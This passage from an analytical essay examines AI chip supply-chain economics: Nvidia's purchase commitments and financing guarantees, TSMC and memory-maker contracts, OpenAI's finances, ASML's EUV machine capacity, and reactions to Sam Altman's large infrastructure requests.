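| July 2026 | 279 | 96 | 24 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 116 | 29 | 13.4 |

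At October's rate of sales, Nvidia would need more than three years to use everything it has promised to buy. But in August, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company forecast that revenue would grow about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028. With that growth, it would use up these purchases in about two years.

Not all of the increase represents extra chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, wrote that the jump to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement" (quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*). Memory prices were rising steeply, so the same number of memory chips added more dollars to the total. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports a larger jump of almost $250 billion in one quarter, citing SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's filing supports an increase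 of only $160 billion in supply and capacity commitments, so the larger figure may include other kinds of commitment.

Nvidia's commitments also run longer. In October 2025 it expected to pay for nearly all of them by January 2027. In August 2026 Kress said the biggest parts fell in the first three years. Nvidia has given suppliers the multi-year commitments that foundries and memory makers want before they build, and it still bears much of the risk that its customers will buy less than it has ordered. Its July filing warns that customers may postpone purchases if they lack data centres or money.

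Nvidia could absorb a fairly large mistake. If 25% of the $390 billion proved useless, the loss would be about $98 billion, or one and a half times Nvidia's reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October. A slump that bad would also reduce its profits, however. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy was sustainable before he left as chief executive in the autumn of 2026.

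### How early orders won N3 capacity

Firm orders can also determine who gets scarce capacity. Patel says that TSMC, unlike the memory makers, has not raised prices to take advantage of the shortage, so it needs another way to choose between customers. He says Nvidia told TSMC how many wafers it wanted much earlier than Google or Amazon did, and was willing to make its orders non-cancellable and non-returnable, and perhaps to pay deposits.

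TSMC then checked whether Nvidia could use the wafers. It asked circuit board makers whether they had enough capacity, and found that Nvidia had also secured the memory. Google and Amazon had some trouble with their own chips, one of which was a couple of quarters late. Apple had used the vast majority of N3 capacity in 2025 but was moving to N2. According to SemiAnalysis figures that the interviewer cited, Nvidia will have more than 70 percent of N3 wafer capacity by 2027.

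Patel infers much of this from supply-chain data, and there are possible explanations other than early orders. He says TSMC prefers to give capacity to products with steady growth, and that Amazon therefore finds it easier to get wafers for Graviton, its ordinary server processor, than for Trainium, its AI chip. Nvidia also makes processors and networking chips on N3, which may have made its orders look safer. It was also already a very large customer.

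Google has had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's chips because it cannot get enough TPUs, though Patel thinks TPUs suit it better. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's buying as a strategy that denies rivals capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. This does deny rivals capacity in the short run, because a firm order for 2026 wafers comes too late for another fab to be built and can only move wafers from one customer to another. TSMC still has time to build capacity for a 2029 order.

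### What the memory makers obtained

After their losses in 2023, memory makers had good reason to ask for firmer contracts. Their older long-term agreements usually fixed the volume but left the price to be renegotiated regularly, and when prices fell, customers often bought less than they had agreed to. These agreements helped memory makers plan but gave them little protection in a glut.

Patel said in early 2026 that Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory suppliers, and that he expected memory prices to double or triple again. In March, Micron announced its first five-year agreement with a customer, which contained more specific commitments than its earlier contracts. By August, Nvidia had $279 billion of commitments, mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026).

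Nvidia's profit margins suggest that this memory was expensive. In August, Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the end of the fiscal year, then recover only to between 72 and 73 percent once Nvidia's own price increases took effect. The contracts either let memory prices move with the market or fixed them at a high level. In a glut, the memory makers would still lose money under the first arrangement, and Nvidia would pay more than its competitors under the second.

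The market research company IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. This is compatible with Han's figure of up to 70 percent, which is an upper limit and applies to the big memory makers. Phone, PC and car makers without agreements have to compete for the remaining capacity. They will bear most of any production shortfall, because the memory makers have to serve their contract customers first.

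The memory makers are expanding, but most of the new capacity will not arrive before 2027. Samsung said in November 2025 that it would resume work on its P5 plant in Pyeongtaek, with production due in 2028. SK Hynix planned to open its first Yongin fab in 2027. Micron expected its first new Idaho fab to produce wafers from mid-2027 and its New York site to add supply from about 2030. In March 2026, Micron raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year to more than $25 billion, over three times what it spent in the last slump.

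A three-year contract does little to protect a new fab. If a memory maker signs one in mid-2026 and opens the fab at the start of 2028, the contract covers only the first year and a half of production. The hypothetical $20 billion fab has fixed costs of $4 billion a year for its first five years, so its owner would still face $14 billion of those costs when the contract ended. A five-year contract would reduce that to $6 billion.

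The agreements therefore protect the memory makers' existing fabs better than the ones they are building. A supplier may still expand, because three years of guaranteed sales at high prices provide cash it can afford to risk. But it has to make its own forecast of demand for 2030 and beyond, or persuade customers to sign for longer.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

A memory maker's contract with Nvidia is one in a series of promises. Nvidia relies on orders from cloud companies, many of which rely on contracts with AI developers. The vast majority of OpenAI's computing is on five-year deals, according to Patel. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that specialises in AI), has more than 98 percent of its capacity on contracts longer than three years. If AI developers cannot pay, the contracts further up the chain will determine which supplier bears the loss.

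OpenAI is the clearest test, because it has promised to spend far more than it earns. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, so it is unclear how much of the difference was a real cut.

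Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because it did not have the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building for OpenAI, fell sharply. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026, and the same suppliers were happy to sign. Their confidence depended on investors' willingness to fund OpenAI, which could change in less time than it takes to build a fab.

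By August 2026, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments included about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, according to Nvidia, with deployments running through 2030. At Patel's estimate of $10 billion a gigawatt, renting that much would cost about $120 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Its revenue would have to rise to 2.4 times that level to cover the rent alone.

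That could happen. Revenue grew about 2.5 times between November 2025 and November 2026, and OpenAI has several years before all 12 gigawatts are running. But the rent estimate is probably too low, because newer systems cost more per gigawatt. If growth has really stalled, OpenAI will need to keep raising money from investors or take less capacity than it planned.

According to Patel, Dario Amodei deliberately signed for less computing than Anthropic might need because he did not want to risk bankruptcy. When demand for its models rose sharply, Anthropic had to find capacity late, from providers it would previously have avoided or through cloud companies that took a share of its revenue. Developers that commit too little pay more later or turn customers away. Suppliers still have a reason to prefer a cautious customer that orders less, because a developer that commits too much may fail and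 leave them with the losses.

### When the supplier finances the customer

Nvidia has dealt with its customers' weak finances partly by using its own money. By July 2026 it had $99 billion of equity investments and had pledged another $25 billion. It had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers alone. Risk-sharing contracts usually move risk from the supplier to the customer, but this spending moves it the other way. Nvidia takes on its suppliers' risk by ordering early, and also some of its customers' risk by investing in them or guaranteeing their payments.

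Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will lease about 4.25 gigawatts to OpenAI for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the site can use only Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia covers defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion in total. The guarantee on each of the nine data centres generally takes effect when that centre's lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first centre to open in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

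Nvidia estimates its potential revenue at about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, so the Ohio site could bring in about $170 billion from one generation of hardware. At a gross margin of 72 percent, that would be about $122 billion of gross profit, more than the whole guarantee. OpenAI may also replace the hardware several times during the lease, which could bring Nvidia more sales.

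Nvidia's guarantees totalled $118 billion in October, up from $108.5 billion three months before, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under them by 25 October. This is unsurprising because the Ohio leases, which account for most of the total, have not begun.

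Nvidia also gives take-or-pay commitments to some neoclouds. It promises to rent part of their capacity, typically for six years, which helps them borrow money to build. The neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. If Nvidia had promised $2 an hour for a chip, the neocloud would rent the chip to somebody else when the market price was $3 and collect $2 from Nvidia when it was $1. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the neocloud's revenue above the guaranteed minimum. These commitments came to $36 billion in July.

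Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The two investors could therefore fund up to half of Anthropic's purchase. Microsoft in turn buys many of its AI chips from Nvidia.

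If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's revenue rises by $10 billion without any money from outside. The chips cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to make. During a shortage, another customer would have paid full price for them, so Nvidia gives up $10 billion in other sales to get its stake. In a glut, nobody else wants the chips, so the stake costs Nvidia only the $2.5 billion it spent making them. Circular deals are therefore most dangerous when demand weakens, because suppliers then have the most to gain from financing their own sales.

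Kress acknowledged in August that "some will call this circular financing", but said that AI developers have real and fast-growing demand, and that Nvidia's systems could serve other customers if a developer failed. She expected roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year to come from developers that rely on its balance sheet. That would be about $180 billion at the growth Nvidia forecast. She said the rest would come from customers that have good credit or are backed by a company that does.

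Her argument is strong if a single developer fails because its rivals have better models. Those rivals would want its computing capacity, and with supply as short as it was in 2026, they would probably pay well for it. The argument is much weaker if customers lose interest in AI generally, or if progress slows so much that all the developers lose their funding at once. Nvidia would then have to honour its guarantees while its equity stakes lost value and rents for its chips fell, and it would still owe its suppliers for the memory.

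In October 2025, AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. If OpenAI buys fewer chips, it gets fewer shares, but AMD could still be left with chips it had ordered for OpenAI. The arrangement also gives OpenAI little cash at the start, when it needs cash most.

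### When customers renegotiate

Some announced deals are not binding contracts. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never signed a binding agreement for that amount, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. A forecast that counted the full $100 billion as money available for chips would have been $70 billion too high, though Nvidia later added the Ohio guarantee.

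Binding contracts also change when demand falls. AMD paid GlobalFoundries to release it from part of its obligation, while Microchip let customers cancel or postpone their commitments to keep their business. A supplier that expects to sell to the same few companies for decades has good reason to compromise. The largest AI customers would probably get generous terms too, because they are so important to chip makers.

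A supplier that refuses to renegotiate may win in court and still not be paid. In the years before 2012, solar panel makers signed long take-or-pay contracts for polysilicon, the purified silicon used in both solar cells and chips. The price then collapsed, and many panel makers could no longer afford what they had agreed to pay. Hemlock, an American producer, sued a German subsidiary of SolarWorld for refusing to take the polysilicon it had agreed to buy. A US court awarded Hemlock about $793 million in 2016, and SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017.

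## How caution adds up along the supply chain

Suppliers that have seen customers cancel orders or default on contracts have good reason to build less than customers ask for. If only one supplier does this, the harm is limited. But AI chips come from a long chain of companies, and each one bases its orders from the next on what it has decided to build. If every company cuts the requests it receives, the cuts multiply from one company to the next.

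Suppose AI developers ask cloud companies for 100 units of computing capacity, and every company in the chain plans for 80 percent of what its customers request. The cloud companies order 80 units from a chip designer, which orders 64 from a foundry, which orders enough machines from ASML to make about 51. ASML plans for about 41. If each company plans for a share s of what its customers request, the nth company plans for sⁿ of the original request.

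| Company | Each plans for 90% | Each plans for 80% | Each plans for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Chip designer | 81 | 64 | 25 |
| Foundry | 73 | 51 | 13 |
| Machine maker | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Machine maker's optics supplier | 59 | 33 | 3 |

A company is more likely to discount the growth its customers ask for than the whole request. If customers want to go from 100 units to 200, and each company in the chain plans for 80 percent of the increase it is asked for, the fourth company expands to only 141.

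The multiplication also assumes that buyers order only what they need. If every buyer inflates its order by a quarter and every supplier cuts it by a fifth, the two cancel out and the fourth company plans for 100. If buyers inflate by half, the same cuts are too small, and the fourth company plans for 207. This is the bullwhip effect, partly offset by the suppliers' caution. Each supplier has to guess how much an order is padded, because a cut that suits a padded order is too deep if the buyer asked only for what it needed.

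Companies can also correct for the same problem twice. If chip designers' plans add up to 120 percent of the market, a foundry that sees all the plans can cut the total by about 17 percent to match the market. ASML cannot easily tell how much the foundry has already subtracted. If it takes another 17 percent off the foundry's order because it has heard that AI companies are overconfident, it will plan for 83 percent of the market.

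In March 2026 Patel claimed that the industry does behave like this. OpenAI and Anthropic know they need some amount X, he said, while Nvidia builds "X - 1", and so does everyone further down the chain. Some suppliers build only half of X because, he thinks, they don't believe AI will become as powerful as its developers expect. Suppliers kept telling his firm that its forecasts were far too high, and when a forecast came true, they said the same about the next year's.

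Patel's account is an analyst's judgment, and "X - 1" has no units. He treats what AI developers want as what they need, but they could be wrong about their own future sales. Wei has said that TSMC doesn't accept the sum of its customers' forecasts, which directly supports Patel's account at one level of the chain. Nvidia fits his description less well than it did in March, because its commitments to suppliers more than tripled between April and October. ASML is a better test, because it is near the far end of the chain and publishes both its plans and its sales.

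### Why EUV machines are slow to make

A chip consists of many patterned layers, and a fab prints the patterns with light. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. The EUV machine then projects the pattern from a mask, which works like a stencil, onto a 26 by 33 millimetre patch of the wafer, and repeats this dozens of times to cover the whole wafer. The fab etches or deposits material according to the pattern, cleans the wafer and starts the next layer. According to Patel, a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of printing, about 20 of which need EUV.

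The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine produces it by dropping tiny beads of tin and hitting each one with a laser several times, first to shape it and then to make it hot enough to glow. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with curved mirrors made by the German company Zeiss, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in a mirror's shape or coating can spoil the pattern. Each new layer on the wafer also has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

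Production is closer to craft work than to mass manufacturing. Patel recalls that each machine has about 18 of these optical parts, so 65 machines need only about 1,200 a year. Zeiss has to make each one almost perfectly, with specialists it cannot train quickly. Cymer, which ASML owns, makes the light source in San Diego, and another major part comes from Connecticut. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart, ships it on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it again at the customer's fab. This takes many months. Patel says ASML's supply chain includes over ten thousand companies, counting its suppliers' suppliers.

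ASML therefore has to forecast demand for Zeiss as well as for itself, so its caution can spread to Zeiss. In 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want, chief financial officer Roger Dassen said on the July 2026 call (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Immersion machines use a longer wavelength than EUV and print through a thin film of water. ASML started 2026 with low output of these machines and had to catch up in the second half. It expected to ship about 130 for the full year, no more than in 2025, despite a chip shortage.

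Zeiss cannot easily make up for such mistakes by moving capacity between products. ASML sells two kinds of EUV machine, which differ in numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Most are low-NA. The newer high-NA machines have larger optics and print finer patterns. Dassen said that Zeiss needs completely different equipment to make the two kinds of optics. If customers want more low-NA machines than ASML planned for, Zeiss cannot use spare high-NA equipment to make the extra optics.

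### How many gigawatts the machines could support

Patel uses the output of EUV machines to estimate how much AI computing the industry could build. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems requires 55,000 N3 wafers, which need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million altogether. The few 5-nanometre wafers and the 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies about five exposures per memory wafer.

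He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year it can then make

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 EUV machines to supply one gigawatt a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. At $300 million to $400 million each, these machines cost about $1.2 billion in total, while building a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. The machines can print chips for another gigawatt each year, so over ten years $1.2 billion of machines would support $500 billion of data centres.

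ASML earns very little of that value, so a missing machine costs its customers' customers far more than it costs ASML. ASML expects a gross margin of about 56 percent in 2026. If an unsold machine were worthless, ASML's critical ratio would be about 0.56, close to TSMC's, and it would plan for only slightly more than median demand. Higher prices would give it a reason to build more. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved, but Dassen said in July that the shortage had given the company more freedom on pricing, which it was using. Because customers order so far ahead, the effect will take time to show up.

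To estimate the limit for 2030, Patel starts with the 250 to 300 EUV machines that chip makers already had in early 2026. He adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and more each year after that, reaching about 100 in 2030, for a total of roughly 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that total could support 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of that capacity.

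The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Assumption | Patel's figure | Alternative | Gigawatts a year with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EUV capacity used for AI | all | half | 100 |
| Machines at work | 700 | 600 | about 170 |
| Exposures per gigawatt | 2 million | 2.5 million | 160 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 110 | about 290 |

Patel says that AI will not get all the machines, since chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers require them too. The figure of 600 leaves out machines that ASML delivers during 2030, most of which will have little time to print anything that year. The number of exposures per gigawatt could rise because memory makers are using EUV for more layers. Three extra layers on every memory wafer would add about 510,000.

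Speed is the most uncertain of the four, and it could change the estimate the most. A product roadmap published by EUV Litho lists ASML's machines at 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D, 220 for the newer NXE:3800E and 250 for the planned NXE:4000F. Patel's figure of 75 is less than half the slowest of these. Fabs run below rated speed, partly because some layers need more light than the rating assumes, and some machines are older and slower. Patel also says he left out speed improvements to keep the sum simple. If the 700 machines averaged 160 wafers an hour, they would support more than 400 gigawatts a year. His estimate of 200 gigawatts is therefore too rough to serve as a ceiling.

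Chip makers could also go back to 7-nanometre designs, which older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print in several passes. Patel thinks this is possible if computing becomes valuable enough, but unlikely. A 7-nanometre chip does less, so developers would have to spread each model over more chips and move more data between them. Data travels at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks.

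Whether EUV machines become the bottleneck depends on how fast demand grows. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. If all of it used Rubin systems, it would occupy 70 EUV machines, roughly a quarter of those in existence. The next table shows what 2030 would require at different growth rates, starting from the same 20 gigawatts:

| Yearly growth in new capacity | Gigawatts added in 2030 | EUV machines needed | Share of 700 machines |
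|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77 | about 270 | 38% |
| 57% | 122 | about 425 | 61% |
| 100% | 320 | 1,120 | 160% |

The middle row uses a growth rate within TSMC's January forecast for AI-accelerator revenue. At that rate there would be enough machines, but AI would take well over half of them, leaving noticeably less capacity for other buyers of advanced chips. If new AI capacity doubled every year, the industry would run out of machines before 2030 unless the machines became much faster.

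### ASML's plans overtake the forecast

In March, Patel said that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade. Four months later, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise its low-NA capacity by 30 percent for 2027, from around 65 machines in 2026, and that it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts the resulting capacity at 85 machines in 2027 and, if the second increase goes ahead, 110 in 2028.

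| Year | Patel's forecast, all EUV machines (March 2026) | ASML's plans, low-NA only (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | no figure | about 110, under investigation |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | no figure |

The two figures for 2026 agree, because ASML also expected to ship four or five high-NA machines. But if ASML follows its plan, it will pass Patel's 2030 figure in 2028. In September JPMorgan analysts met Dassen and reported that the company was looking at more than 110 EUV machines for 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. In October ASML confirmed that it wanted to go beyond the second 30 percent.

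The extra machines don't change Patel's estimate for 2030 by much, because the existing fleet is so large that a few years of higher output change the total slowly. His forecast implies about 430 new machines from 2026 to 2030. If ASML reached 110 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, it would make 480 over the same period, and the total fleet would be about 7 percent larger than he estimates. If it kept growing by 30 percent a year, it would make about 590, and the fleet would be nearly a quarter larger.

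Dassen said the 30 percent increase for 2027 would give customers about 45 percent more new wafer capacity, because ASML would ship newer, faster models. Chip makers are also buying upgrades for machines they already own, partly because they have little clean-room space for new ones. Service and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than it had forecast.

On the July call, Dassen told an analyst that ASML was not waiting for purchase orders before it expanded. It did not yet have orders for 110 machines in 2028, but customers' forecasts were strong enough for it to prepare. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the planned capacity would meet demand, though he warned that demand was still changing. ASML was trying to match what its customers told it and acting somewhat ahead of their orders, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate policy of building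 X − 1.

By October, ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 was too small anyway. Fouquet said it would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. Customers had kept raising their forecasts, and some had asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. They may expect the AI boom to last that long. But they also know that ASML is running short, so some may be asking for more than they need to secure a share of the supply.

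ASML's sales forecasts for 2026 followed a similar path:

| Date of forecast | Forecast for 2026 sales |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | not below 2025 (which came to €32.7 billion) |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion |

Between January and October the midpoint rose by 22 percent, twice as much as the revenue implied by TSMC's forecasts did. Part of the reason is that chip makers keep their old machines. A foundry with 100 machines that plans to grow by 10 percent buys 10 more. If it decides to grow by 15 percent instead, it buys 15, so a small change in its plan raises its supplier's sales by half. When a cautious foundry lowers its planned growth by a few points, its supplier's sales fall by a much larger percentage. Prices and upgrades also affect ASML's sales, so this cannot explain the whole difference.

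Much of the early caution came from ASML's customers. In October 2025, ASML (2025) promised only that sales would not fall. It had just received €5.4 billion of net orders in a quarter. In the next quarter, three years after ChatGPT's release, it received €13.2 billion, according to the transcript of its January call, StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML could hardly have justified a large expansion from its earlier orders, whatever AI developers at the other end of the supply chain were hoping for.

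### What happened to the 2022 targets

ASML had planned to be much larger by this point. In November 2022, it told investors that it would raise its yearly capacity to 90 low-NA EUV machines and 600 DUV machines by 2025 or 2026, and to 20 high-NA machines by 2027 or 2028 (ASML, 2022). It expected demand for wafers of all kinds to grow by 6.5 percent a year over the decade, partly because governments wanted their own chip factories. It presented the plan less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the plan did not account for the AI boom.

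In 2025 ASML sold 48 EUV machines, including high-NA ones, a little over half of its target of 90 for low-NA machines alone. The 65 it planned for 2026 would be 72 percent of that target, and the 85 planned for 2027 would still fall short. DUV sales were probably further behind. ASML sold 266 new lithography machines of all types in the first three quarters of 2026. If it sold 150 more in the fourth, the year's total would be about 60 percent of the 690 low-NA and DUV machines in the 2022 plan.

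These figures compare sales with a target for capacity, and a factory that can make 90 machines will ship fewer if customers don't want them. Demand was weak for a time, and in the third quarter of 2024 ASML received only €2.6 billion of net orders, €1.4 billion of them for EUV (ASML, 2024). But ASML cannot have had capacity for 90 EUV machines ready in 2026 either, or it would not have needed another year to reach 85. It seems to have slowed its expansion when orders were weak, much as memory makers did after 2022.

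If ASML had sold 90 EUV machines in 2025, chip makers would have had 42 more, enough for about 12 extra gigawatts a year by Patel's arithmetic. They would also have needed fab space for them. On the January call, an analyst estimated that ASML had orders for 114 low-NA machines but that its sales forecast implied it would ship only about 56 in 2026. Dassen thought 114 was a little high, and said shipments would depend to a large extent on how quickly customers finished their fabs. ASML's caution was therefore only one limit on supply, and for part of this period the wait for finished fabs mattered more.

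In 2022 ASML overestimated how many EUV machines it would sell by 2025, but its sales forecast for that year was much more accurate. It forecast sales of €30 billion to €40 billion for 2025 and €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030*. Sales in 2025 were within the forecast range. ASML repeated its 2030 forecast in January 2026, but it was too cautious about how AI would affect its sales, and by October it expected to reach the bottom of the 2030 range that same year.

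The unfinished expansion was still useful. Dassen said that ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the items with the longest lead times and were now getting more out of them. ASML can reach 110 low-NA machines a year in its existing clean rooms by moving prototypes and research machines elsewhere and assembling each machine faster. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, but Dassen does not expect the site to help until after 2028.

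## How chip leaders respond to claims of enormous growth

Most requests to TSMC and ASML come from customers with products to sell and orders to place, but a few AI executives have asked for far more capacity than anyone had ordered. The best-known request came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in late 2023 began pitching a worldwide programme of new fabs and data centres to investors, governments and chip makers.

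### What Altman asked for

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, wrote that the upper figure was 13 times the world's 2023 chip sales. According to GZERO Media, Altman reportedly wanted Middle Eastern investors to pay for the plants and TSMC to build and run them.

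The fullest account is a September 2024 New York Times article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Two people briefed on the conversation said Altman had visited TSMC's headquarters and told executives it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs and additional data centres. One of the two said the executives thought this so absurd that they started calling him a "podcasting bro".

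OpenAI told the Times that it had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring investments of hundreds of billions. It added that everyone's spending on AI infrastructure could total trillions of dollars over several decades. Altman had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that he never said OpenAI was raising $7 trillion.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Times put the cost of a fab at up to $43 billion, so 36 fabs would cost up to about $1.5 trillion. Most of the $7 trillion must have been for data centres and power, which other companies could have paid for. The accounts still differ on whether Altman presented the total as money he meant to raise himself.

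Only one anonymous source reported the nickname, but C.C. Wei expressed his doubts publicly. At TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, he called Altman "too aggressive for me to believe", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* explains that TSMC feared it could not keep so many fabs at least 80 percent full, and that its own forecasts did not show enough demand for more than 30 new ones.

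The hypothetical $20 billion fab described earlier earns $1.6 billion a year at 80 percent of capacity, but 36 such fabs running at 50 percent would together lose $18 billion a year. Outside investors might have covered the loss, but the surplus wafers would also have pushed down prices at TSMC's existing fabs.

TSMC was right to doubt the full plan. Even if each of the 36 fabs made only 20,000 wafers a month, they would make 8.6 million a year. By Patel's estimate, that is enough for about 140 gigawatts of Rubin systems, seven times what he expected the United States to add in 2026.

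But TSMC could have built a few of them. By October 2026 it was planning 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad, 张 reports. That is about half of Altman's number, though not all of the plants will make wafers. If TSMC had started a few extra fabs in early 2024, they would have opened in 2026 and 2027, during the shortage.

### From trillions of dollars to a gigawatt a week

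By September 2024, Altman was talking about electricity instead of trillions of dollars. At the White House, he presented a study that called for data centres that would each use 5 gigawatts, hold 2 million AI chips and cost $100 billion. A Japanese official had laughed that spring when OpenAI said it wanted 5 gigawatts. Fortune (2024) compared 5 gigawatts to the output of about five nuclear reactors, and reported that the head of the power company Constellation had heard Altman wanted five to seven such data centres.

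A year later Altman wrote that he wanted to create "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". The Information reported that he was aiming for 250 gigawatts in the long run. Microsoft's Azure cloud business, the second largest in the world, ran on about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2023.

The new goal of a gigawatt a week was larger than the one TSMC's executives had reportedly mocked. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $2.6 trillion a year and pass $7 trillion in less than three years. It would take about 2.9 million N3 wafers a year. TSMC said in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박. Growth of 7 percent on 17 million wafers is about 1.2 million, so the goal would take up well over two years of TSMC's usual growth.

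OpenAI's deals since then are much smaller. In the autumn of 2025 it announced 10 gigawatts of systems with Nvidia, 6 with AMD and 10 with Broadcom, which together equal half a year's output from the factory Altman imagined. Nvidia now puts its own share at about 12 gigawatts, which raises the total to about 28. Spread over 2026 to 2030, that is less than 6 gigawatts a year, about a ninth of the pace he wanted, and some of it is still only planned. If Altman meant the whole industry rather than OpenAI alone, the goal is closer, since Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts for the United States in 2026 is about 40 percent of it.

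One deal does match the goal. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's projects, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. At Patel's figure of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would support about 64 gigawatts a year. But the letters don't oblige OpenAI to buy the wafers.

Altman has an incentive to name a high figure. If suppliers believe him and build too much, computing gets cheaper for OpenAI, and the suppliers are left with idle fabs.

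### The chip companies' own large claims

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was one of the first to reject the $7 trillion figure. In February 2024 he said that people who reach such sums forget that computers will get faster, so fewer will be needed. If computers did not improve, he joked, the world would need "14 different planets" to fuel it all, Tom's Hardware reported. He forecast $1 trillion of data-centre building over the next four to five years, according to DatacenterDynamics.

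Huang was right that chips would improve, but buyers used more computing instead of spending less. Within two years, Nvidia was forecasting that annual AI infrastructure spending would reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030. At that rate, the industry would spend Altman's $7 trillion about every two years.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, has made the longest series of market forecasts. Her figures and Huang's are hard to compare because they measure three different things:

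- Chip sales are what Nvidia, AMD and others receive for their products.
- Data-centre spending includes those chips, along with buildings, cooling and power equipment.
- Gigawatts measure a site's power, whatever it costs.

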